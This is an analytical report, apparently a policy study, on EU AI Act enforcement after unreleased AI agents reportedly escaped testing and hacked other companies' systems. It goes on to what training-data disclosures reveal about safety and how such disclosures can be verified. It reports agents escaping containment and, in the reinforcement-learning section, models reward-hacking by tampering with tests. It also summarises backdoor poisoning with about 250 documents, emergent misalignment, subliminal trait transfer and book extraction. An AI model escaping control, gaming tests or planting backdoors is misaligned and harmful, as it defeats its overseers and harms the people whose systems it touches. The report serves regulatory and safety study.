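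Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026), published two days later, explains that proceedings could open in December but might slip to January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. As of 6 December, there were no formal proceedings against either company.

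Training data played no visible part in the inquiries. The companies' own disclosures, their duty to report serious incidents and public alarm were enough to start them, and the reported questions were about containment, testing and the damage done. Officials could reasonably also ask how the models were trained, since a model that hacks a website to get a better test score may have learned in training that only the score matters.

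The Commission can also examine frontier models without relying on the data duties. In September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic had offered the agency access to Mythos.

### Does the Act apply before release?

The agent cases may depend on an exemption for "research, testing and development" of models not yet placed on the market or put into service. The models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent inside another company's live systems is certainly in the real world, but OpenAI had not planned to test it there. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says a central question in the case is whether the Act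 covers models that escape from testing.

The Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This is persuasive for a model that later reaches the market, but it does not settle whether the duties apply to one that never does. The Commission also told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. It plans to decide case by case.

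Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He said the Act would need to change if the exemption proved broad enough to cover the incidents, because the danger arises when a technology becomes available, not only when the public gets access to it. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, thinks the existing text is sufficient. He argues that it cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment.

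Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus. He told Soares that the AI Act is product legislation, built on concepts such as placing on the market, so it is hard to tell how it applies to unreleased models. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, was more pessimistic and told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market. That seems to conflict with the Commission's powers under Article 93. He makes a better practical point that a model may remain on the internet anyway.

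Bloomberg's sources mentioned a narrower theory, in which the incidents would count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then focus on what the companies did to foresee and prevent an escape, regardless of what the models did afterwards. It would still have to show that the duty to assess risks applied during the research.

The dispute also affects the data duties, although nobody quoted in it raises the point. If the exemption is broad, the AI Office gets no training summary for an unreleased model, however dangerous. If internal use counts as placing a model on the market, a company would arguably owe a public summary as soon as its own staff began to use the model in earnest. Companies would resist that strongly, since the summary could reveal what they were building months before release. A safety case could thus extend a data duty, the reverse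 of what the foothold argument predicts.

### Staff and complaint tools

The published staffing figures are hard to reconcile. In June 2026, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A month later, The Next Web reported that the unit about to use the new powers had 36 people. On 31 July, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, an Associated Press story (McNeil, 2026), reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

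| Date | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | more than 140 | The whole AI Office |
| June 2026 | over 40 | AI safety unit |
| 28 July 2026 | 36 | Unit using the enforcement powers |
| 31 July 2026 | 38 | Additional staff to monitor AI companies |

The last three figures could be counts of roughly the same group at different times. If the 38 were new posts, they would nearly double the number of people supervising frontier models. None of the figures covers the staff who handle copyright or training summaries, so we can't tell how the Office divides its time between the two subjects.

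It does have other channels for finding out about breaches, which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes:

- a complaint tool, which anyone can use to report the provider of an AI system that the AI Office supervises;
- a channel for companies that build products on a general-purpose model and want to report the model's provider;
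- a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers of AI systems or general-purpose models.

PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that only whistleblowers can remain anonymous. Everyone else must give a name and contact details so the Office can judge whether they are entitled to complain.

These tools do little for the people the training summary was meant to help. The general complaint tool is for AI systems such as chatbots, but the duty to publish a summary falls on the provider of the underlying model. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, also says in its guidance that a complaint must concern a system the Office supervises directly. A novelist who suspects that a company left a pirated library out of its summary is neither a downstream provider nor an insider, so none of the three tools clearly fits. The novelist can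 still write to the AI Office, but has no dedicated form.

The whistleblower tool is more useful for both kinds of enforcement. An engineer could use it to report that a summary omits a dataset or that a company ignored a failed safety test, and the same engineer might know about both. But the Commission launched it at the end of November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*), about nine months before the first formal requests about summaries, so enforcing the data duties cannot be the reason it exists.

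The same goes for the Office's scientific support. The Office appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, partly to help test and evaluate models. The Commission recruited the scientific panel's 60 independent experts for skills such as evaluating capabilities, assessing risks and measuring computing power. The Commission's list of the experts' fields does not include copyright or dataset documentation, though at least one member, Céline Castets-Renard, helped write the copyright part of the Code.

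### What outsiders wanted first

The AI Office faced pressure from the European Parliament and from rightsholders. In March 2026 Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI. According to a Commission reply that July, Parliament considered EU law, including the AI Act, insufficient to deal with the licensing of protected works and possible infringements (European Commission, 2026). Rightsholders had been making similar complaints since the drafting of the Code.

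After the agent incidents, most outside experts who commented on enforcement wanted the Office to do more on safety. Uuk welcomed the requests to companies without summaries as a necessary first step, but wrote that information requests alone were "not enough to enforce the AI Act". Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thought the legal powers were adequate but wanted the Commission to give the Office more political backing, money and expertise. He also called for fines large enough to deter irresponsible companies.

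Soares asked Harshvardhan Pandit, one of the researchers who graded the summaries, about the escaped agents. Pandit suggested checking whether companies were keeping their safety commitments in the Code, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident. He also wanted regulators to say which measures they might require, for example cutting a model's internet access until its developer had fixed the problem. He warned that a company could claim to have shut down the model and moved on to another. None of his suggestions in that article involves training data. This suggests that a specialist in training summaries did not see them as the obvious tool, though the evidence is weak because the question was about hacking.

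Christoph had proposed sending requests to every signatory of the Code, but the Office was more selective. It pursued companies that had not published disclosures or had not replied, and it did not send safety requests to some providers of advanced models because it was already talking to them. This saves work but leaves the Office without comparable formal answers from the whole industry.

### Side by side, with safety ahead

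The institutional claim is true of the AI Office so far only if the copyright requests built up staff, records or routines that the safety work then used. The order of events makes this unlikely. Officials were already discussing systemic risks with providers in 2025. The safety unit, the whistleblower tool and the scientific panel all existed before 24 August, and the AI Office sent its first formal questions about safety in the same week as those about copyright.

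Drafting formal requests to more than 30 companies on three continents, tracking the deadlines and reading the replies may have given officials useful practice for the formal requests they sent OpenAI and Anthropic only weeks later. But the safety requests would have given them much of the same practice. The copyright requests mainly added to the total and, probably, put the AI Office in contact with smaller developers that had no safety duties and might otherwise have heard nothing from it. That contact could become useful if one of those developers later released a dangerous model.

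There is just as little evidence that the two kinds of work competed. If an official needed two weeks for each of 30 replies about copyright, the work would take 60 weeks, or somewhat more than a year for one person, which an office of 140 people could spare. The workload would grow quickly if officials began to test whether summaries were accurate, but no account suggests that they have.

If either side has lost out, it is probably the data side. Between late July and early December, the agent cases went from voluntary briefings to formal requests and then to preparations for formal investigations. In that period, the press reported no fine, order or model evaluation over a missing summary. Some companies may have quietly published one after a letter, which would count as a success. Journalists also have more reason to write about rogue agents than templates. Even so, this is roughly the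 neglect that Blankvoort and colleagues feared.

Four months is a short time, and the formal investigations could still change this assessment. If the Commission opens them and includes the data duties in Article 53 alongside the safety duties in Article 55, officials could examine in a single case how OpenAI and Anthropic trained the models and how they lost control of them. If it relies on Article 55 alone, the most important enforcement action under the Act so far will leave out the data duties.

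## What could training data tell a safety regulator?

Training data strongly affects what a model knows and how it behaves, so a regulator with enough access could learn a lot from it. The disclosures that the AI Act requires contain much less information. The public training summary is not enough to fully answer any of the safety questions that researchers have linked to training data. The confidential Model Documentation Form is enough to fully answer one, about which models generated the synthetic data. For several of the others, officials would learn more by testing the model than by reading about its data. The foothold argument's informational claim is therefore much stronger for datasets than for descriptions of them.

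### From descriptions to the full dataset

Shen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of documentation and three kinds of direct access. The table applies them to the 20 billion tokens of biology papers that the fictional company Fernhill could leave out of both its public summary and its confidential record.

| Level of access | What officials get | What they would learn about Fernhill's biology papers |
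|---|---|---|
| Dataset documentation | A description of the data and how the developer processed it | That the data includes "science", unless Fernhill volunteers more |
| Supply-chain documentation | Who collected, sold, labelled or generated the data, and on what terms | Where the papers came from, if Fernhill lists every source |
| Membership queries | A yes or no on whether a particular item is in the data | Whether Fernhill used a paper that officials already have in mind |
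| Samples | Part of the data, or the prompts that generated it | That there are many such papers, and roughly how many |
| Full access | The whole dataset for one or more stages of training | Every paper |

The biology papers make up one in every 600 of Fernhill's 12 trillion tokens. If officials drew 10,000 passages of equal length at random, about 17 would come from these papers, so even a small sample would reveal the collection.

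Membership queries, which ask whether a given text is in the training data, work best for long and distinctive texts. A common phrase appears in so many places that the answer isn't useful. Shen and colleagues found no current transparency policy that requires developers to answer such queries, although the AI Office could formally request the same information if it showed a need.

Full access covers everything on the other levels except the supply chain. A dataset may not record who wrote each sentence or which model generated it, and the text's origin is the most important fact for one of the safety questions below.

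### Dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing biology related to weapons from the training data keeps a model ignorant of it. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of text, and filtered the data for some of them. They measured the models' knowledge of the subject with a public multiple-choice test whose questions are harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

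The filter started with a blocklist of terms that are common in texts on the unwanted subject and rare elsewhere. If a document contained at least two of them, a small classifier judged whether it was really about that subject. The project's own summary, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, puts the list at about 6,000 terms and the number of documents filtered at more than 400 million. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of the pre-training documents. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

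On the harder version of the test, the filtered models scored about the same as random guessing, and they did not get noticeably worse at unrelated subjects. They still showed substantial resistance to relearning the filtered material after being fine-tuned on 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 steps. Developers can add safeguards after pre-training instead, but attackers can usually undo those within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

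This gives a regulator a reason to ask about filtering. A model may fail to give a dangerous answer because it lacks the information or because it was trained to refuse, and the two cases look alike until someone fine-tunes the refusal away. Good documentation of a filter is evidence that the model lacks the information, which matters most for open-weight models. A regulator can also get evidence from fine-tuning attacks, which took about 17 hours on two chips in the study. They would need more compute on a frontier model, but an office that has the weights can run them without knowing anything about the data.

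Later work by laboratories suggests that results depend heavily on how a developer filters the data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to a random baseline, so the models apparently kept much of the knowledge.

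*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared removing whole documents from training data with removing only the relevant words inside them. The unwanted subject was medicine, and the models had up to 1.8 billion parameters. After word-level filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Both filters worked better on larger models. The comparison shows that models can learn from short passages in documents otherwise unrelated to the subject, which a list of websites would not reveal.

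A statement that a developer "filtered for biosecurity" could describe very different models. O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers mentioned filtering, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, what method they used, or how they checked the result. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the big companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it".

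The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is no clearer. It lists "pretraining data filtering for harmful content" among the developer's safety measures. The details cover duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and the developer leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" for the future. A reader who saw only the first phrase could easily assume that the filtering covered more harms than it did.

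Documentation that answered those four questions would give a regulator most of what it needs. To check the filter, officials could read a sample of the documents that the blocklist flagged but the classifier let through, since mistakes are most likely there. Some of this material should stay confidential, because a collection of everything a filter removed would make dangerous information easier for an attacker to find. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their collection as a precaution, even though it covered only a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

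Hazardous text in a dataset is also weaker evidence of danger than it seems. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method for confining unwanted knowledge to particular parameters so that the developer can remove it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) suppressed medical knowledge during pre-training. An attacker needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning data to bring their model up to an unfiltered model's level on medical text as to do the same with a model protected only by data filtering. A developer using either method could train on hazardous text and use that text to make its model safer.

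### Poisoned data

Someone may poison a model's training data to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Ordinary safety tests can miss a backdoor because the testers do not know the trigger.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would control a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested that assumption by training 72 models, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The harmless backdoor made the model write gibberish after the trigger. The attack did not succeed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

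The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. In another experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. Frontier models are much larger than any the researchers trained, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) points out that an attacker's documents would also have to survive the developer's filtering.

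Sampling is nearly useless for finding the poisoned documents, though it would easily find Fernhill's biology papers. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest model in the study was trained on about 260 million of them. A random sample of 100,000 would have about a 9% chance of including any of the 250 poisoned documents, and an official who read one might mistake it for ordinary web junk. The public list of crawled domains would not help either, because outsiders can add content to large, reputable websites.

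Full access would let the AI Office run its own search, but the developer is much better placed to do that. The Office could more realistically ask for documentation of how the developer screens its data. It could also examine the model. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes defences that check models for poisoning using access to their internals and a small set of clean data, without the training set.

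Data access would be more useful after someone has found a trigger. Searching the training data for the trigger could show where the poisoned documents came from and which other models were trained on them. That would work only if the developer had kept the data.

### Leaked test questions

A test score means little if the answers were in the model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for leaked questions in four public base models, which are models that have been pre-trained but not yet turned into assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a new question from the same test, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the test, with the correct answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the answer.

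Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a spelling mistake in the original. It also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9% of the first and none of the second. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 tests and gave no credit for leaked questions:

| Base model | Original average | Average without leaked questions |
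|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last after the correction. The correction is harsh, because a model might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. It could also miss leaks, since a model may have learned a question without reproducing it word for word.

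The same researchers found signs of leakage after pre-training. While solving 9 of 63 computer tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro appeared to state rules found only in the hidden tests. The older Kimi-K3 appeared to do so on 1 of 63. An automatic judge counted these cases, and the result does not show how the rules reached the model.

These tests measured capability, but leakage could also distort safety tests, in either direction. A model that has memorised answers about hazardous biology looks more dangerous than it is, while one trained on a refusal test looks safer than it is.

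Shen and colleagues suggest that a regulator ask for documentation of data processing if it only wants an assurance that the developer removed test questions from the training data, and use membership queries if it wants to check. But sending a developer secret test questions reveals them. Queries would also miss other ways a model can gain an advantage on a test. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and synthetic data can still lead a model to the answer after a developer has deleted the original questions. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes how a developer can, without using the training data at all, repeatedly check its model against the same test and adjust it to the results. Writing new questions and keeping them secret would often be simpler than investigating the data.

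### Traits inherited from other models

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) studied how such text can pass a trait from one model to another. They told a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The researchers call this effect subliminal learning and first reported it in 2025.

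In a more worrying version, the teacher gave malicious answers. The researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output, but the student still gave misaligned answers, such as ones endorsing violence, to about 10% of neutral questions. When the teacher wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems instead, the figure was about 8%, against less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

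Students picked up the trait only if they had started from the same base model as the teacher or one that behaved very similarly. The researchers also proved a theorem that helps explain why. It covers the case where both models start with the same weights and the teacher takes one small training step. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, it almost always moves partly in the direction of the teacher's change and never against it.

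It is unclear how much subliminal learning matters for frontier models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it disappeared with full fine-tuning. It did appear with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights instead of the weights themselves, but it was fragile. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 13% when it had none. The normal rate was 9%. These experiments used small open-weight models. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the researchers could not tell whether the same explanation holds for the GPT models in the original study.

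If the effect occurs in practice, reading the data will not reveal it, because the numbers look like any other numbers. A record of which model generated them is more useful. Cloud and colleagues conclude that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and data come from. This is the best support for the informational claim where disclosure is limited to documentation, and the AI Act's template includes a place to list the models that generated synthetic data.

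Public summaries give the least detail about a company's own unreleased models. These are probably the riskiest teachers, because they are the most likely to share a base model with the company's next product. The confidential record also covers these models, so the AI Office could ask the company about their origin and behaviour.

The trait may also be detectable from the model itself. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports identifying inherited traits from the changes that fine-tuning made to a student model's weights, without using the training data.

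### Small datasets with broad effects

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not mention them. They expected the model to write bad code, but it also praised Nazi ideology and said that AI should enslave humans. They call this emergent misalignment. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of ordinary questions, compared with 0% for the original model. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

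One of their control experiments shows how little a summary of training data could reveal. When they used the same insecure code but had the user ask for it, for example for teaching, the broad misbehaviour did not appear. A description such as "6,000 examples of code with vulnerabilities" would fit both datasets, so an official would have to read some of the examples to notice the difference. Even then, the official might not be able to predict the misbehaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts surveyed before the effect was widely known failed to predict it.

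Fine-tuning data alone does not determine how a model will behave. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict a model's behavior after fine-tuning from its internal activity beforehand, which suggests that the starting model matters too. Officials could still use a sample of the fine-tuning data to decide which tests to run.

Pre-training data can also affect a model's character. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about AI systems. Adding documents in which AI behaves well reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, while adding documents in which AI misbehaves raised the scores. Later training reduced these differences but did not remove them. To use this finding, a regulator would need to know how much of each kind of text the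 developer used, and neither EU document calls for that information.

### Comparing the needs with the disclosures

The table compares these safety questions with the two EU documents. The levels of access are judgements based on the experiments, except the level for leaked tests, which follows Shen and colleagues.

| Safety question | Access needed | Public template | Model Documentation Form |
|---|---|---|---|
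| Did the developer filter out hazardous knowledge? | Detailed dataset documentation | Not answered | Partly answered, in a general description of filtering |
| How much did the filter miss? | Samples, or tests of the model | Not answered | Not answered |
| How does the developer screen for poisoned data? | Detailed dataset documentation | Not answered | Partly answered, if the provider mentions it |
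| Is there poison in the data? | Full access, or tests of the model | Not answered | Not answered |
| Did the developer try to remove test questions? | Dataset documentation | Not answered | Partly answered, if the provider mentions it |
| Are particular test questions in the data? | Membership queries | Not answered | Not answered |
| Which models generated the synthetic data? | Supply-chain documentation | Partly answered | Answered |
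| Does the fine-tuning data teach harmful behaviour? | Samples | Not answered | Not answered |
| How much text shows AI behaving well or badly? | Documentation with amounts | Not answered | Not answered |

Five of the nine questions can be answered from documentation alone, so the AI Office could learn much more without seeing any of the data. Most of the gaps come from information the forms leave out.

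### What the data cannot show

Even a regulator with the whole dataset would know little about a model's access to tools. O'Brien and colleagues gave models trained on filtered data the summary of a relevant biology paper with each question, and the models answered well. A search tool could therefore supply much of the information that filtering removes. The researchers add that the model may offer little extra help in such cases, because a person could use the same search tool directly.

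Training data also cannot show how well a company protects its model's weights, because what a model learned from does not affect how hard it is to steal. The data is indirectly relevant to the harm a theft could cause, since a thief who can fine-tune a stolen model will find it easier to remove a learned refusal than to restore knowledge that the developer filtered out.

A deployed agent's behaviour depends partly on its instructions, its permissions and how closely people watch it. The companies whose agents escaped from tests in 2026 could have published perfect training summaries without telling anyone whether their test environments were secure.

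The largest gap is in reinforcement learning. Developers increasingly run it in interactive environments, such as a simulated computer where the model can write programs, run them and try again. Suppose Fernhill writes 10,000 programming tasks of 500 tokens each, and the model attempts each task 1,000 times, generating 20,000 tokens per attempt. Fernhill has then written 5 million tokens, less than a millionth of its original dataset, while the model has generated 200 billion, none of which came from a website, a publisher or a data broker.

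A disclosure duty designed for crawled text suits these tasks poorly, because they are tiny and may have no outside source. Fernhill could keep transcripts of the attempts and show officials a sample, but the template does not require one.

The scoring rule can matter more than the tasks. If a program only has to pass a set of tests, the model may learn to tamper with the tests, a kind of cheating known as reward hacking. An official who read all 10,000 written tasks would find nothing wrong with them. Reward hacking can also spread into other behaviour. Betley and colleagues cite research in which training on examples of it caused emergent misalignment.

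Pre-training data will still matter. Rathi and Radford argue that models get their capabilities from large-scale pre-training and that later training mostly brings them out. That is plausible for factual knowledge, such as how a virus works, because a model cannot easily discover these facts by practising. It is less convincing for skills such as breaking into a computer network, where a model can try thousands of approaches and learn which ones succeed.

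For those skills, a regulator would want to know what the model practised and what earned it a high score. The short description of the training stages in the Model Documentation Form may give some idea of this. The public summary does not have to cover this, so Fernhill could give its next model ten times as much hacking practice and publish almost the same summary.

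## How can a regulator check that a disclosure is true?

A regulator who can only query a model may be able to show that the developer used a particular text, but cannot show that a list of training data is complete. To check completeness, officials need the developer's records, preferably ones finalized before the developer knew what officials would examine. The AI Act makes developers describe their training data, but neither the public summary nor the Model Documentation Form requires them to keep the data.

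### Two kinds of error

A disclosure can list data that the developer did not use, or leave out data that it did use. Shen and colleagues call these problems of precision and recall.

Officials can test whether a company used the data it claims to have used, because they know which items to check. If a company says it trained its model on a public dataset of careful refusals, officials can compare how well the model predicts those texts with how well it predicts similar texts from elsewhere.

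When a company leaves a collection out of its disclosure, regulators have no title to test. If Fernhill, the invented company from earlier sections, omitted its collection of biology papers, the model's knowledge of biology would be weak evidence of the omission, because it could come from encyclopedias and news articles that Fernhill did disclose. Regulators could guess at likely collections and test for each one, but even a hundred negative results would not show that the list was complete.

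A developer's claim to have filtered out hazardous material is just as hard to check, because the regulator would have to confirm that something is absent. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists how to prove that a developer did not use a given dataset as a question for future research. Other statements are too general to test. Shen and colleagues cite a range for the number of data points, which nobody can verify with access only to the model.

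### Testing whether a model saw a text

Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a given text. Training on a text usually raises the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens in it. The simplest tests flag any text that is unusually predictable to the model, but some texts, such as standard legal clauses, are predictable to any model. Stronger tests compare the model with reference models that were not trained on the text.

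Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to evaluate one of the strongest tests for whether a text was in a model's training data. They measured how often the test scored a text from the training data higher than one from outside it. Random guessing would achieve 50%. When each model was trained on its data only once, as is common in large training runs, the result stayed below 70% at every model size. For the largest model, with about a billion parameters, it was 55%.

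Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tested whether documents used in training can be identified, under fairer conditions than any outside investigator could arrange. They used OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developer publishes the training data and its exact order, and repeated a late stage of its training with some documents swapped. From each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, they chose one at random to include. The original model was an almost perfect reference because its training data was the same apart from the swaps. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unused documents, the test identified only 3.8% of the documents that had appeared once in training.

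They also found that the model's predictions changed for documents it had never seen. Scientific papers outside the training data became more predictable because the model had been trained on other papers from the same archive, and this shift was larger than the effect of training on a particular paper. This could badly mislead a copyright owner about whether their work was used in training. It matters less to a safety official, who mainly wants to know whether the model has learned the subject, but asking the model questions about the subject would show that more directly.

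Even a much better test would produce many false accusations if the developer used few of the works tested. Suppose a test flags 90% of used works and 5% of unused ones, and officials apply it to 1,000 works, of which the developer used 20. It would correctly flag 18 works and wrongly flag 49 of the other 980, so only about 27% of its flags would be correct. The table repeats the calculation with the rates that Banaei and colleagues measured.

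| Test | Used works flagged (of 20) | Unused works flagged (of 980) | Share of hits that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed test, 90% and 5% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| OLMo, text seen once | 0.8 | 9.8 | 7% |
| OLMo, text seen eight times | 15.8 | 9.8 | 62% |

The last row is a rough estimate because it comes from only about 100 pairs of scientific papers. The number of false hits grows with the number of works tested. Publishers suing OpenAI in New York assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). If OpenAI had used none of them, a test with a 1% false positive rate would still flag about 108,000.

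The test works much better on collections of documents, because small effects add up. In the OLMo experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a set of documents. But officials would also need a close reference model and similar documents that the developer certainly did not use. With an earlier published version of OLMo as the reference, the test needed 87 pairs. The AI Office could improve its chances of detection by asking the provider for token probabilities and earlier versions of the model.

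Membership inference is also more effective on fine-tuning data than on pre-training data, according to the survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025). *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proposes a way to test whether a developer used particular prompts for reinforcement learning. The test requires token-level outputs and the base model, or a model very close to it.

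For a commercial model, nobody outside the company can measure the test's error rate. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, explain that this would require retraining the model without the disputed text. They suggest another method, in which a publisher could add a random number to an article before publishing it, then check whether the model assigns that number a higher probability than the alternatives. If the publisher picked the number from a million possibilities, a model that wasn't trained on the article would have at most a one in a million chance of ranking it first.

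A regulator could adapt this method to test a developer's claim that its crawler follows robots.txt, by asking websites that have opted out of AI training to plant such numbers. The numbers would have to be online before the crawler visited, and probably in many places, because a single exposure leaves a weak trace.

### Getting the model to repeat a text

Extraction means getting a model to reproduce text it memorised in training. An investigator supplies the opening of a work and checks whether the model continues it word for word. Zhang and colleagues consider a long match convincing because it is extremely unlikely unless the model trained on the text. Short matches are weaker evidence. Shen and colleagues cite research in which models joined fragments from other texts to complete passages that were not in their training data.

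*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports recovering large parts of some popular books from Meta's Llama models. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to do the same with four commercial models. They recovered nearly all of one novel from one model but only 4% of it from another, and most of their attempts on other books produced 10% or less. A failed attempt doesn't show that a book was absent from the training data, since the model may have been trained on the book without memorising it, or may refuse to repeat it.

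Extraction also does not reveal where the developer got its copy, which could have been licensed or pirated. It is probably even less useful for safety, because models tend to memorise texts that appear many times in their training data, such as famous novels, while a specialised paper on modifying viruses may appear only once.

### Reading a random sample

Officials with access to the dataset can find omissions by reading a random sample, without knowing what to look for. If some kind of material makes up a share *p* of the documents, a random sample of *n* documents includes at least one example with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A sample of 4,000, the size that Chinese rules use for checking training text, has about a 98% chance of including material that makes up 0.1% of the documents. At a minute per document, one person could read the sample in about 67 hours.

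Sampling fails when the material is as rare as the 250 poisoned documents described earlier. If a dataset contains a billion documents, a sample of 4,000 has about a 0.1% chance of including any of those 250. Officials would need to draw about 12 million documents for a 95% chance, and software would have to read most of them.

The developer must also let officials sample the data it actually used. Otherwise, Fernhill could delete the biology papers from the copy it shows officials, and even a random sample of that copy would contain none of them.

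### Fixing the record in advance

A cryptographic commitment lets officials detect whether a developer has replaced or altered files since committing to them. The developer runs each file through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint, and gives the fingerprints to officials. Changing a single character in a file would change its fingerprint, so officials can later confirm that they are seeing the original file without having held the data in the meantime. The fingerprints do not prove that the developer trained on those files, or that it used no others.

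*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that developers save their code, the order of their training data and regular snapshots of the model. Regulators would hold only digital fingerprints of these records, and both sides would run the checks on computers they trusted. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) developed working tests for such records and called the goal "proof-of-training-data".

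A regulator can test a disclosure against snapshots of the model saved during training. A model remembers its most recent training data best, so each snapshot should do unusually well on the data that the developer lists immediately before it. If a stretch of training looks suspicious, the regulator repeats it and compares the results. To make forgery harder, the developer must compute the order of the data from a hash of the dataset, so that changing one document would scramble the whole order.

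The new tests added as little as 1.3% to the cost of training. In experiments on a small model, repeating a stretch of training revealed undisclosed data that made up only 5% of that stretch. But the method can miss modest amounts of data added in only a few stretches, so Choi and colleagues concluded that it could not yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. It also does not cover reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of the data during training.

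Small undisclosed additions to the training data are hard to detect partly because repeating a training step on different hardware gives a slightly different result. Chips add long lists of numbers in different orders and round along the way, so officials have to tolerate small mismatches. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) solved this for a model with 1.6 billion parameters by fixing the order of every calculation. They published the full dataset, the code and a snapshot every 100 steps, so anyone can repeat any step of the model's pre-training on ordinary hardware and get exactly the same result. If they had trained on even one undisclosed document, the step that used it would almost certainly not match.

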